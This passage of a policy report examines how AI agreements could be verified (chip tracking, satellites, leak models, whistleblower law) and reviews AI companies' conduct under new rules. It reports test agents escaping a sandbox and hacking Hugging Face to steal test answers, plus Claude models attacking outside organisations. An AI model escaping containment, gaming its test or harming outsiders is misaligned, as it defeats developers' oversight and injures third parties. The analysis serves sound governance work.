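The same approach works to some extent in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW, though Epoch AI had no right to inspect the site. That counts against Koonin's view that nobody could check on authoritarian states. But Epoch AI relied partly on Huawei's own disclosures, and a government hiding a site would not publish any.

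A secret project might also be detected through the people it recruits. Barnett notes that few researchers can meaningfully advance frontier AI, so a government that recruited many of the best might find it hard to hide their disappearance.

### What they can't see

A satellite image doesn't show what a data centre's chips are being used for, because the same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or choose advertisements. Epoch AI sometimes can't tell which company is using a data centre, let alone what the company is using it for.

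A finished model is even harder to monitor because it is only a file. The largest openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Developers also routinely make many copies during training. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. A state that trained a forbidden model and then destroyed every copy could not prove to its rivals that it had done so.

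Using a model also takes far less equipment than training it. Barnett estimates that a frontier model might need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Inspectors trying to prevent a dangerous model from being trained can concentrate on large sites, but once it has been trained, they have to consider every small cluster that could run a copy. Replacing an army or a civil service would still require visible data centres, because running millions of copies at once takes a large amount of compute, but someone who needed only a few copies, for example to plan a coup, could run them without such data centres.

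Counting chips does even less to reveal whether a company has trained secret loyalty into its models. The company could do that training in a declared data centre, within every compute limit, as part of developing a lawful product. Outsiders could discover it only by examining the model itself or hearing from someone who knew.

### Three tasks for inspectors

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, ask which part of an agreement on AI would become unenforceable first. (A GPU is the most common type of AI chip.) They imagine an agreement with a compute threshold, under which inspectors must monitor every group of AI chips large enough to cross it. The inspectors would have three tasks:

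- watch declared facilities, so that nobody uses them for forbidden work
- track new chips, so that all of them go to monitored facilities
- find existing chips that someone has hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could already watch declared facilities well enough. Inspectors would have continuing access to the chips, along with cameras and power meters, and could re-run samples of the declared work to check that it was genuine. If they still had doubts, they could have the chips switched off and check that they stayed off. A lower threshold would mean more sites and higher costs, but each chip would be as easy to watch as before. This argument's weakness is its reliance on switching chips off as a last resort. That would prove compliance, but it would also stop the chips' useful work, and governments would be reluctant to agree to it.

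Tracking new chips should also remain possible, because so few companies make them. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to its installation in a monitored site, and governments would stop production at any factory that inspectors couldn't track. Some chips might still go missing, since smuggling already happens. A small theft matters more when the threshold is low, but tracking doesn't stop working at any particular size.

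Finding hidden chips is harder because smaller sites give off weaker signals and there are more places to look. Pilz and Heim, whose estimates Koopmanschap and Barten use, put the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Smaller sites also have fewer staff and generate fewer permits and sales records.

Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, which is enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. That many chips would fit in about 2,000 square metres, but they give off so much heat that they need cooling equipment normally found on much bigger buildings, which makes the site stand out. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with only 3% of smaller ones. The cooling for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and the cooling for 100 is unremarkable.

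The 10 MW limit comes from a single analysis, by Joshua Clymer, of how well a program recognised data centres in satellite images. The program found all those above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. But as chips improve, 10 MW can power more compute. It would power nearly 12,000 H100-equivalents at the efficiency of Colossus 2, but fewer than 5,000 at the efficiency of Huawei's site.

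All this assumes nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not confidently rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger one would be hard to hide.

### How many chips are unaccounted for?

Koopmanschap and Barten report that public research had located facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and had traced 15.7 million to an owner. Both totals are in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips differs.

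The 15% figure is out of date. It seems to come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which counted about 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents at 13 American sites in November 2025. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, though the true share could be between 30% and 79%. Most of the rest is probably not hidden, since Epoch AI prioritizes the largest sites and knows that it misses many below 100 MW.

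Of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents that Koopmanschap and Barten list without a named owner, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers whom Epoch AI counts as a group. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller owners, which according to Epoch AI's *FAQ* include specialised cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses that buy their own chips and scientific laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. In the worst case, one organisation would have them all, giving it about two-thirds as much compute as Colossus 2, but they are more likely to be scattered among many owners.

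Knowing who owns a chip gives inspectors someone to ask about it, though it doesn't reveal where the chip is. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies own more than 70% of the world's AI compute and that Chinese companies own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

A government can find hidden chips much more easily at home than in a rival country. At home it can demand electricity records, search buildings and question a company's suppliers under oath. It can also use aircraft and drones, which get closer than satellites but which a foreign state can keep out of its airspace. The difficulty of finding hidden chips is therefore mainly an objection to treaties between states. A company that broke its own country's rules would have much more trouble hiding a large project, provided its government wanted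 to find it.

### How low can a threshold go?

Whether a hidden site matters depends on what it could do before anyone noticed. Agreements usually express a compute threshold as the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals for international agreements with such a threshold. The strictest would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, another sets the limit at 10²⁵, and the other two set it at 10²⁷.

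The times in this table assume that the chips work at 40% of their maximum speed:

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | How visible the site is from above | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very visible | 1.5 days | 5 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Usually visible | 15 days | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Hard to distinguish | 5 months | 40 years |
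| 100 | 0.1 MW | Not distinctive | 4 years | 400 years |

Satellites could therefore do much to enforce a limit of 10²⁷ operations. A site small enough to escape notice would take more than four years to exceed it, and other evidence might emerge by then. A limit of 10²⁵ is much harder to enforce, because 1,000 chips could exceed it in five months, well within the 12-month response window in Gan's example.

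A high threshold is easier to police, but it only helps if models trained below it are harmless, and that becomes less likely as researchers find ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, a task that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 370 after three years:

10,000 ÷ 3³ ≈ 370

The actual rate may be much faster. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of a tenfold fall each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. At the tenfold rate, the same task would need only 10 chips after three years.

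| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips needed after three years for a task that takes 10,000 today | Time until a task that takes 100,000 chips today takes 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1,250 | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 370 | 2.1 years |
| 10 times | 10 | 1 year |
| 50 times | Less than 1 | 7 months |

Under the central estimate, a project that satellites can easily detect today would be barely detectable a year from now.

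Other estimates vary just as widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's range of two to six times a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute that favours halting frontier AI development, gets its figure of 60 by giving some levels of ability more weight than others. The median across those levels is 16. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a median of about 10, but its individual estimates run from 2 to 400, and its authors consider the method quite unreliable.

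A tiny cluster might also benefit less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes in how developers build and train models, both of which help more when developers use more compute. In one comparison, the modern design needed 6.3 times less compute than an older one in a very small training run, and 26 times less in a run thirty times as large. If this pattern holds, someone cheating with a few hundred chips would miss much of the improvement that large developers get. But the experiments were far smaller than real training runs, so nobody knows how far the pattern extends.

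Better training data accounts for some of the rest, and stronger models often produce that data. Developers can train a small model with little compute by having it imitate a large one. In an early example, the imitation kept 97% of the original's ability with 3% of the compute. A developer breaking the rules could use this method to approach a level someone else had already reached, but it is less useful for overtaking everyone.

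### Does a small hidden project threaten anyone?

Falling compute requirements are more dangerous under a freeze than during a race. In a race, the leading developers use the same efficiency gains and also add chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. A hidden site of 10,000 chips would therefore fall further behind each year, and anyone seeking a decisive advantage would need enormous, visible data centres.

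A treaty that stopped everyone else would remove this protection. The cheater would only have to pass the level where the others stopped, and would need fewer chips each year to do it. Gan's response window shrinks because compute keeps growing during a pause. Better methods would also shrink it, even if no one built another chip.

Barnett therefore wants a ban on large training runs to come with limits on research into more efficient AI. Inspectors could keep a list of leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. This might be feasible while a few people make most of the progress, but it would be intrusive and would largely fail once AI systems could do the research themselves.

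Training compute has also become a less reliable guide to what a model can do. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that legislators chose this measure when bigger training runs reliably produced better models and only a few large companies could afford them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. An American executive order, since revoked, used a threshold of 10²⁶. Neither threshold counts the extra computing time that models now use to give better answers. Barnett adds that dangerous abilities gained this way might still require a large cluster, in which case inspectors already watching large sites would have a chance of noticing.

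### Layers of verification

Since every method has gaps, the main proposals combine several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers, any one of which could in principle verify compliance if fully developed. The paper draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, and covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

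| Layer | How it would reveal a breach | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips keep protected records of what they have run | Some exist, but states could probably get around them |
| Devices on the cables between chips | Inspectors compare the data passing through with the declared work | Still research |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors check whether the declared work explains all the activity | Still research |
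| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Answers contradict each other or the records | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants and intercepted communications | Already in use |

Chip-based methods could eventually give the most precise evidence, but rival states would have to trust that nobody, including the manufacturers, had tampered with the equipment. Older chips might need replacing, though inspectors could add external devices to some of them instead. Methods that rely on people need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose loyal staff and trained them to lie.

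Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could count chips in person and that future chips could report their own location. A chip would exchange signals with several servers in known places, and the delays would show roughly how far it was from each one. The chips would have to be secure enough that nobody could fake their replies.

Checking what the chips are doing is harder. A data centre could account for all its computing time to show that too little is left for a forbidden training run. Inspectors would check this account by re-running part of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. No such shared facility exists, and a state might not want to hand over the programs its military or companies run.

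Scher and Thiergart also propose limiting the connections between groups of chips. Chips in a group of 128 might exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. They could still answer users' questions, because text contains little data, but they couldn't efficiently join thousands of others in a large training run. Inspectors wouldn't need to see any of the owner's code. Scher and Thiergart think these limits would require only minor changes to existing equipment. They also estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of tamper-resistant monitoring processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

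In the meantime, inspectors can often make up for missing technology with more access. A state that can't prove remotely what its chips are doing can let inspectors into the building. But more access also creates more opportunities to spy, which is Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security.

Several weak methods can add up to a useful deterrent. Suppose that whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each have a 15% chance of exposing a breach within a year. If the chances are independent, the combined chance is

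1 − 0.85³ ≈ 39%

That is more than the 32% needed to deter cheating at the start of Gan's example. But the 15% is invented, and the methods are unlikely to be completely independent. For example, a government that is good at frightening its staff will face fewer whistleblowers and informants, and its staff will lie more consistently in interviews.

### How quickly would anyone notice?

A cheat who builds a new data centre gives others plenty of warning. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and satellites can track the work from when the ground is first cleared. Investigators might find a breach involving a project of that size before training starts.

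A cheat who diverts a declared data centre gives almost no warning. The building and chips are already there, and training may take only a few months. If inspectors make one surprise visit a year, at a random time, they have a 25% chance of arriving during a three-month training run. Permanent cameras and meters would do much better, provided someone could interpret the readings. As thresholds fall, inspectors may fail first at finding hidden sites, but the fastest breach would probably happen at a declared one. Watching declared sites is therefore more urgent than Koopmanschap and Barten's ranking implies.

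Copying a finished model is faster still and leaves hardly any time to respond. Satellites and chip records would not help much once the file had left the building, but someone who worked there might notice.

### How long can a group keep a secret?

The physicist David Robert Grimes published a simple model of leaks in the journal PLOS ONE in 2016, in a paper called *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. Grimes wanted to know whether large conspiracies, such as a faked Moon landing, could have stayed secret. The model assumes that each person who knows has the same small chance, r, of exposing the secret in any year, whether on purpose or by accident. If N people know, the chance that the secret has come out after t years is

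L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ])

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the N people gives the secret away in a given year. For small groups it is close to r × N, so doubling the number of people roughly doubles the risk.

Grimes estimated r from three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, an FBI scandal over flawed forensic evidence, and the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. The lowest estimate was about four exposures a year for every million people who knew. The FBI case gave a rate sixty times as high.

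The original paper also applied the formula to groups that shrink as their members die. For these groups, the calculated chance that the secret had already come out fell over time, which is impossible. A correction published later in 2016 addressed this error, which doesn't affect groups of constant size.

Suppose that an AI company needs 5,000 people for a secret project, and that a rival can do the same work with 50 people and many AI systems:

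| People who know | Chance of exposure in one year, lowest rate | Chance of exposure in five years, lowest rate | Chance of exposure in one year, FBI rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2% | 10% | 51% |
| 50 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 1.2% |

With 50 people, exposure within a year is unlikely at either rate. Replacing staff with AI would therefore weaken one of the few detection methods that are ready to use. It would also remove people who could refuse to take part.

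Even the larger group might keep its secret long enough. At the lowest rate, 5,000 people have only a 2% chance of exposing it within a 12-month response window. Grimes built his model to show that huge conspiracies eventually fail, but an AI project might need to stay secret only for months.

The model is crude. Grimes used only secrets that came out, so the true rates may be lower. At the lowest rate, a secret shared by 30,000 people has an even chance of exposure within six years. The Soviet biological weapons organisation Biopreparat had about that many staff at its peak, yet its secret lasted more than fourteen years. Many of its staff probably knew only part of the secret, and those who knew more had good reason to fear the state. The model also doesn't account for how people choose whom to trust. The 50 people left in an automated company would probably include its most loyal and best-paid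 employees, so they might be less likely to talk than the average employee in a large workforce.

A secret project still needs outsiders to deliver chips, install cooling and supply electricity, though they may not know what the site is for.

AI systems might help expose a breach or refuse to take part in one. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing them to refuse to violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. The organisation that trains the system could also secretly remove the refusal, so inspectors would have to check the model as well as the chips.

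### What the law offers a whistleblower

An employee who knows about a breach must weigh the benefit of reporting it against the risk of losing their career. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act is meant to reduce that risk. Under sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the state's Labor Code, a frontier developer may not punish certain employees for reporting a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person in the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the company's response.

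The whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovered a secret training run by chance might not qualify, and an outside contractor would not. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the legislature for late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards critics had sought.

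The word "illusion" is slightly too strong, because an older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in general when they report to the authorities what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. The gap in protection is widest for conduct that is dangerous but legal. A chief executive who kept the company's best model for private use might not break any law or create an immediate risk of mass casualties. In that case, an engineer outside the safety team who reported it would have little protection under either law.

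New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, covers current and former employees as well as independent contractors. It applies to breaches of the law and to substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, but a plan to concentrate power may not fit that description either.

The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors, former staff and job applicants, and in some circumstances people who go to the press. But it doesn't override the rules on classified information, so it would do little for someone who worked on a secret government project. That person would also be reporting to the state that was breaking the rule.

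## How have AI companies behaved under the rules so far?

Rules written for frontier AI are new. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against general-purpose models that August. Until then, companies had mostly made voluntary promises.

Critics often accuse AI companies of cheating on these rules and promises, and they may mean any of four things:

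- **A clear breach.** The company does something that no reasonable reading of the rule allows.
- **A disputed reading.** The company and its critics disagree about what the rule requires.
- **Conduct the rule doesn't cover.** The company does something alarming that the rule's authors didn't think of or chose to leave out.
- **Rewriting one's own rule.** The company changes a promise it wrote itself and then keeps the new version.

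Larger fines and more inspectors help mainly against clear breaches. Someone with authority has to settle disputes over what a rule means, and legislators have to close gaps in the law. A company will stop rewriting its promises only if someone else has a say in them.

### What California's law requires

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists the main duties under California's SB 53. Developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before they release a new frontier model, send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. They have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if harm is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The office must start publishing anonymised summaries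 of the incident reports by January 2027.

SB 53 also requires a company to follow the safety framework it writes for itself (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that this sets a very low floor, because a company can pick any plan it likes and change it as needed, as long as it is honest.

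Because companies have much of the expertise, SB 53 lets them design their own precautions and has them disclose the evidence, while public bodies check what they say. The law's defenders have a good reason for starting there. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, legislators who act early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53's approach should teach legislators a lot about AI risk. But a company can usually avoid breaking the law by promising less, so good compliance with SB 53 will be weak evidence that companies would obey a more demanding rule.

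### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, meaning it might help someone do serious damage by hacking.

OpenAI's framework requires models with a high cybersecurity risk to have safeguards against deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI seemed to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards.

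OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a high-risk model could also work by itself for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had led the benchmarks for autonomous work, so OpenAI couldn't be sure that the new one lacked this ability. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

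This reading is disputed. If the framework didn't express what OpenAI meant, the company could have amended it before the release. Instead, it explained its interpretation in a document published with the model, which weakens its case. But unclear drafting doesn't prove bad faith, and the Midas Project hasn't shown that the missing safeguards caused any harm.

The case also exposes a flaw in the law's design, which let OpenAI write the rule, interpret it, and run the tests that decided whether it applied. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. If a regulator read safety frameworks the same way, companies would have a reason to write them clearly.

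California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is the official who can seek penalties under SB 53. In February, his office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Bonta has since announced an investigation and lawsuit against OpenAI, but they concern a later and much more serious event.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, without the filters that normally block such behaviour. AI agents running on the models exploited a software flaw to escape from the closed test environment onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI worked out that its agents were responsible only after Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI, according to a letter to OpenAI from the Iowa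 Attorney General's Office (2026) and the attorneys general of 14 other states.

SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules didn't cover the attack, and OpenAI announced it voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The state also said the attack didn't reach the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under the California Business and Professions Code, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

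The reporting rule, then, doesn't cover the attack. But the meaning of OpenAI's framework may still be in dispute. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts asked whether OpenAI had properly applied the safeguards it promises for large-scale internal use of its models. These are safeguards against a deceptive or disobedient model, the same kind the Midas Project had looked for in February.

State governments turned to older laws. On 3 August, the 15 attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. They asked it to preserve its records, protect employees who spoke up, and stop this kind of test until it had shown it could run one safely. California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation, and his office served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative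 Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The US Federal Trade Commission was also reportedly stepping up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI under state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed by the California Attorney General's Office, alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions, broke its own internal policies and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, OpenAI responded that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem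 that every major AI laboratory had identified, and said it had cooperated constructively and would continue to do so.

Other companies have had similar incidents. Four days before California's suit, advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, under the same unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents including an intrusion into an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

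These cases show that a company can fall outside the law on frontier AI and still face subpoenas and lawsuits. But general laws mostly work after the damage is done, and the state may struggle to learn what happened. According to California's complaint, OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered the subpoenas with public information and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has ruled on those allegations. If they are true, California learned roughly how many times OpenAI had lost control of its agents but couldn't get the details of every case, even though it knew which company to question and had the legal power to do so.

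A secret bid for power might also be harder to discover than this attack. Hugging Face, the victim, had its own security staff and good reason to complain. There would be no such victim if a company quietly kept its best model for its executives or trained the model to be secretly loyal to them.

### How California responded

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. It wanted developers to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

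This was a change of position. OpenAI had opposed a stricter bill in 2024, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, and it didn't support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it. Calvin found OpenAI's account of its past support "a little funny" but welcomed the request, because policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before its release.

The request came in the last days of California's legislative session. On 9 September, Newsom signed two laws that OpenAI supported, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). One sets criteria for independent organisations that check AI systems, and the other creates a register of AI auditors by 2029. Both cover who may check AI companies, not which incidents the companies must report. Later that month, Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of the 2024 bill, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California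 agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

Scott Wiener, who wrote the older bill, thinks Newsom should have signed it. The bill would have required safety tests for some models before release, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of a test OpenAI was already running. So whether the bill would have prevented the attack depends on how well it would have made companies secure their tests.

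### Did companies keep their voluntary promises?

Companies were making safety promises for years before any of these laws took effect. In July 2023, seven American companies made eight commitments to the White House, including to test their models before release and to protect model weights from theft. Nine more companies joined later. In 2025, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 on these commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, using only what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

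A company that scored zero may have protected its weights well but published nothing about it, and companies have sensible reasons not to describe their security in detail. The promises were also so vague that the researchers had to invent much of the marking scheme. The scores are therefore a better measure of whether outsiders could check the promises than of whether companies kept them.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. Twelve companies eventually published frameworks. In late 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed these against 65 criteria, based on how other dangerous industries manage risk, and scored them between 8% and 35%. Most of the frameworks didn't specify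 what level of ability would make the company pause development, so nobody can say when the most important Seoul promise applies or whether a company has broken it.

The closest thing to a clear breach in this record is a missed deadline. In February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft framework and said it would release a revised version within three months, but it took six. xAI was not punished for the delay and did not lose anything obvious because of it.

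The Midas Project keeps a public record of changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. Its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* concludes that when a commitment conflicts with releasing a model, companies seem to put the release first. The group looks for failures, so its record probably leaves out many occasions when a company delayed a release or added a safeguard as promised. Its examples are still a reason not to rely on a promise that becomes expensive to keep.

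### When companies rewrite their own rules

A company can openly change a promise it finds too burdensome. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards weren't ready for them. A version from October 2024 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. The third version, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what others did. It separated the precautions Anthropic would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take, and it tied any delay largely to whether Anthropic was ahead of its rivals.

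OpenAI has a similar clause. Since April 2025, its Preparedness Framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says that it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules again because its agents had escaped, so companies may also make their frameworks stricter.

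Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses address the fear that rules put companies that follow them at a disadvantage. If every developer promises to be careful only as long as the others are, no one has to fall behind for being careful. As in the repeated games described earlier, this arrangement may also discourage carelessness, because a company that drops its safeguards can expect its rivals to drop theirs and cancel out much of its gain.

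But players in those games need to be able to see what the others are doing. AI companies don't know much about one another's unreleased models, and each company decides for itself whether a rival's conduct justifies a change. A company that wants to relax its safeguards can probably find a rival that seems reckless enough to justify it. And if several companies have such clauses, the least careful one could release all the others from their promises.

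SB 53 gives companies another reason to weaken their frameworks. Before 2026, a company could promise a great deal at no legal risk. Now it can be penalized for breaking its published plan, so promising less is safer. There is no evidence that the law caused any of the changes above, but a regulator should watch for companies weakening their promises once those promises become enforceable.

### The White House Accord

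On 29 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face attack, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up:

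| Layer | Who does the work | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The staff who train and deploy models | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking |
| Internal checks | A separate team in the company | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems |
| External audit | An independent auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls are working |
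| Board oversight | An independent committee of directors | Receive reports from everyone above and make sure the company acts on them |

Banks and other large firms use similar layers, which can work well against carelessness. An audit of OpenAI's test environment might have found the flaw that let its agents out. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

The accord has no penalties or enforcer and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting the companies to accept responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

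The accord depends heavily on the board to guard against concentration of power. The internal and external auditors report to a committee of the company's own directors, who may have little power over the chief executive. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can replace the directors. If an honest auditor discovered that a chief executive with that much control had trained a model to be secretly loyal, the auditor would report it to directors the chief executive could remove.

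The accord is too recent to score, but the promises of 2023 suggest what to look for. If the companies publish their auditors' names and findings, outsiders will be able to tell whether they are keeping to the accord. If they don't, researchers may again have to give companies zeros because they disclosed nothing.

### What the European Commission has done

The European Commission has much stronger powers over AI companies than California or the White House has chosen to take. It can impose the fines described earlier, evaluate models itself and restrict their sale in Europe, but so far it has mainly asked companies questions.

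The Commission sent general requests to more than 30 companies in August. In October it wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents. Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude models had also reached the internet during tests and attacked outside organisations. The Commission wanted more detail and asked whether any victims were in the EU, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal investigations of both companies could open in December or January. Publicly, the Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

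The companies may argue that the Act doesn't apply. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers were already contesting its reach in October. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A test that was supposed to stay in a closed environment but ended up on the open internet doesn't fit either description neatly. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

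The scope of the exclusion matters a great deal for concentration of power because a company could gain a decisive advantage from a model it never puts on the market. If the exclusion is broad, the heaviest fines in any frontier AI law would not apply to that model. The escapes may then be conduct the rules don't cover, as with the gaps in SB 53. If the Commission's lawyers are right, the escapes could instead be the first clear breaches of the AI Act. This will remain in dispute until a court decides.

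### The breaches that nobody has reported

Public records of misconduct leave out whatever companies have managed to hide. Suppose that ten companies each committed one secret breach this year, and that each breach had a 5% chance of becoming public within the year. If the chances were independent, the chance that none of them would have come to light is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the lack of a proven secret breach in a law's first year is weak evidence of compliance. The Soviet biological weapons programme would also have looked like perfect compliance for most of its existence.

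People inside OpenAI had known for months about some of what later became public. The New York Times reported in September, as Basu notes, that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings well before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The public and regulators heard about the warnings only after the attack. Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents in the days after OpenAI's announcement, and it isn't clear when anyone would have learned of them if Hugging Face had been less alert.

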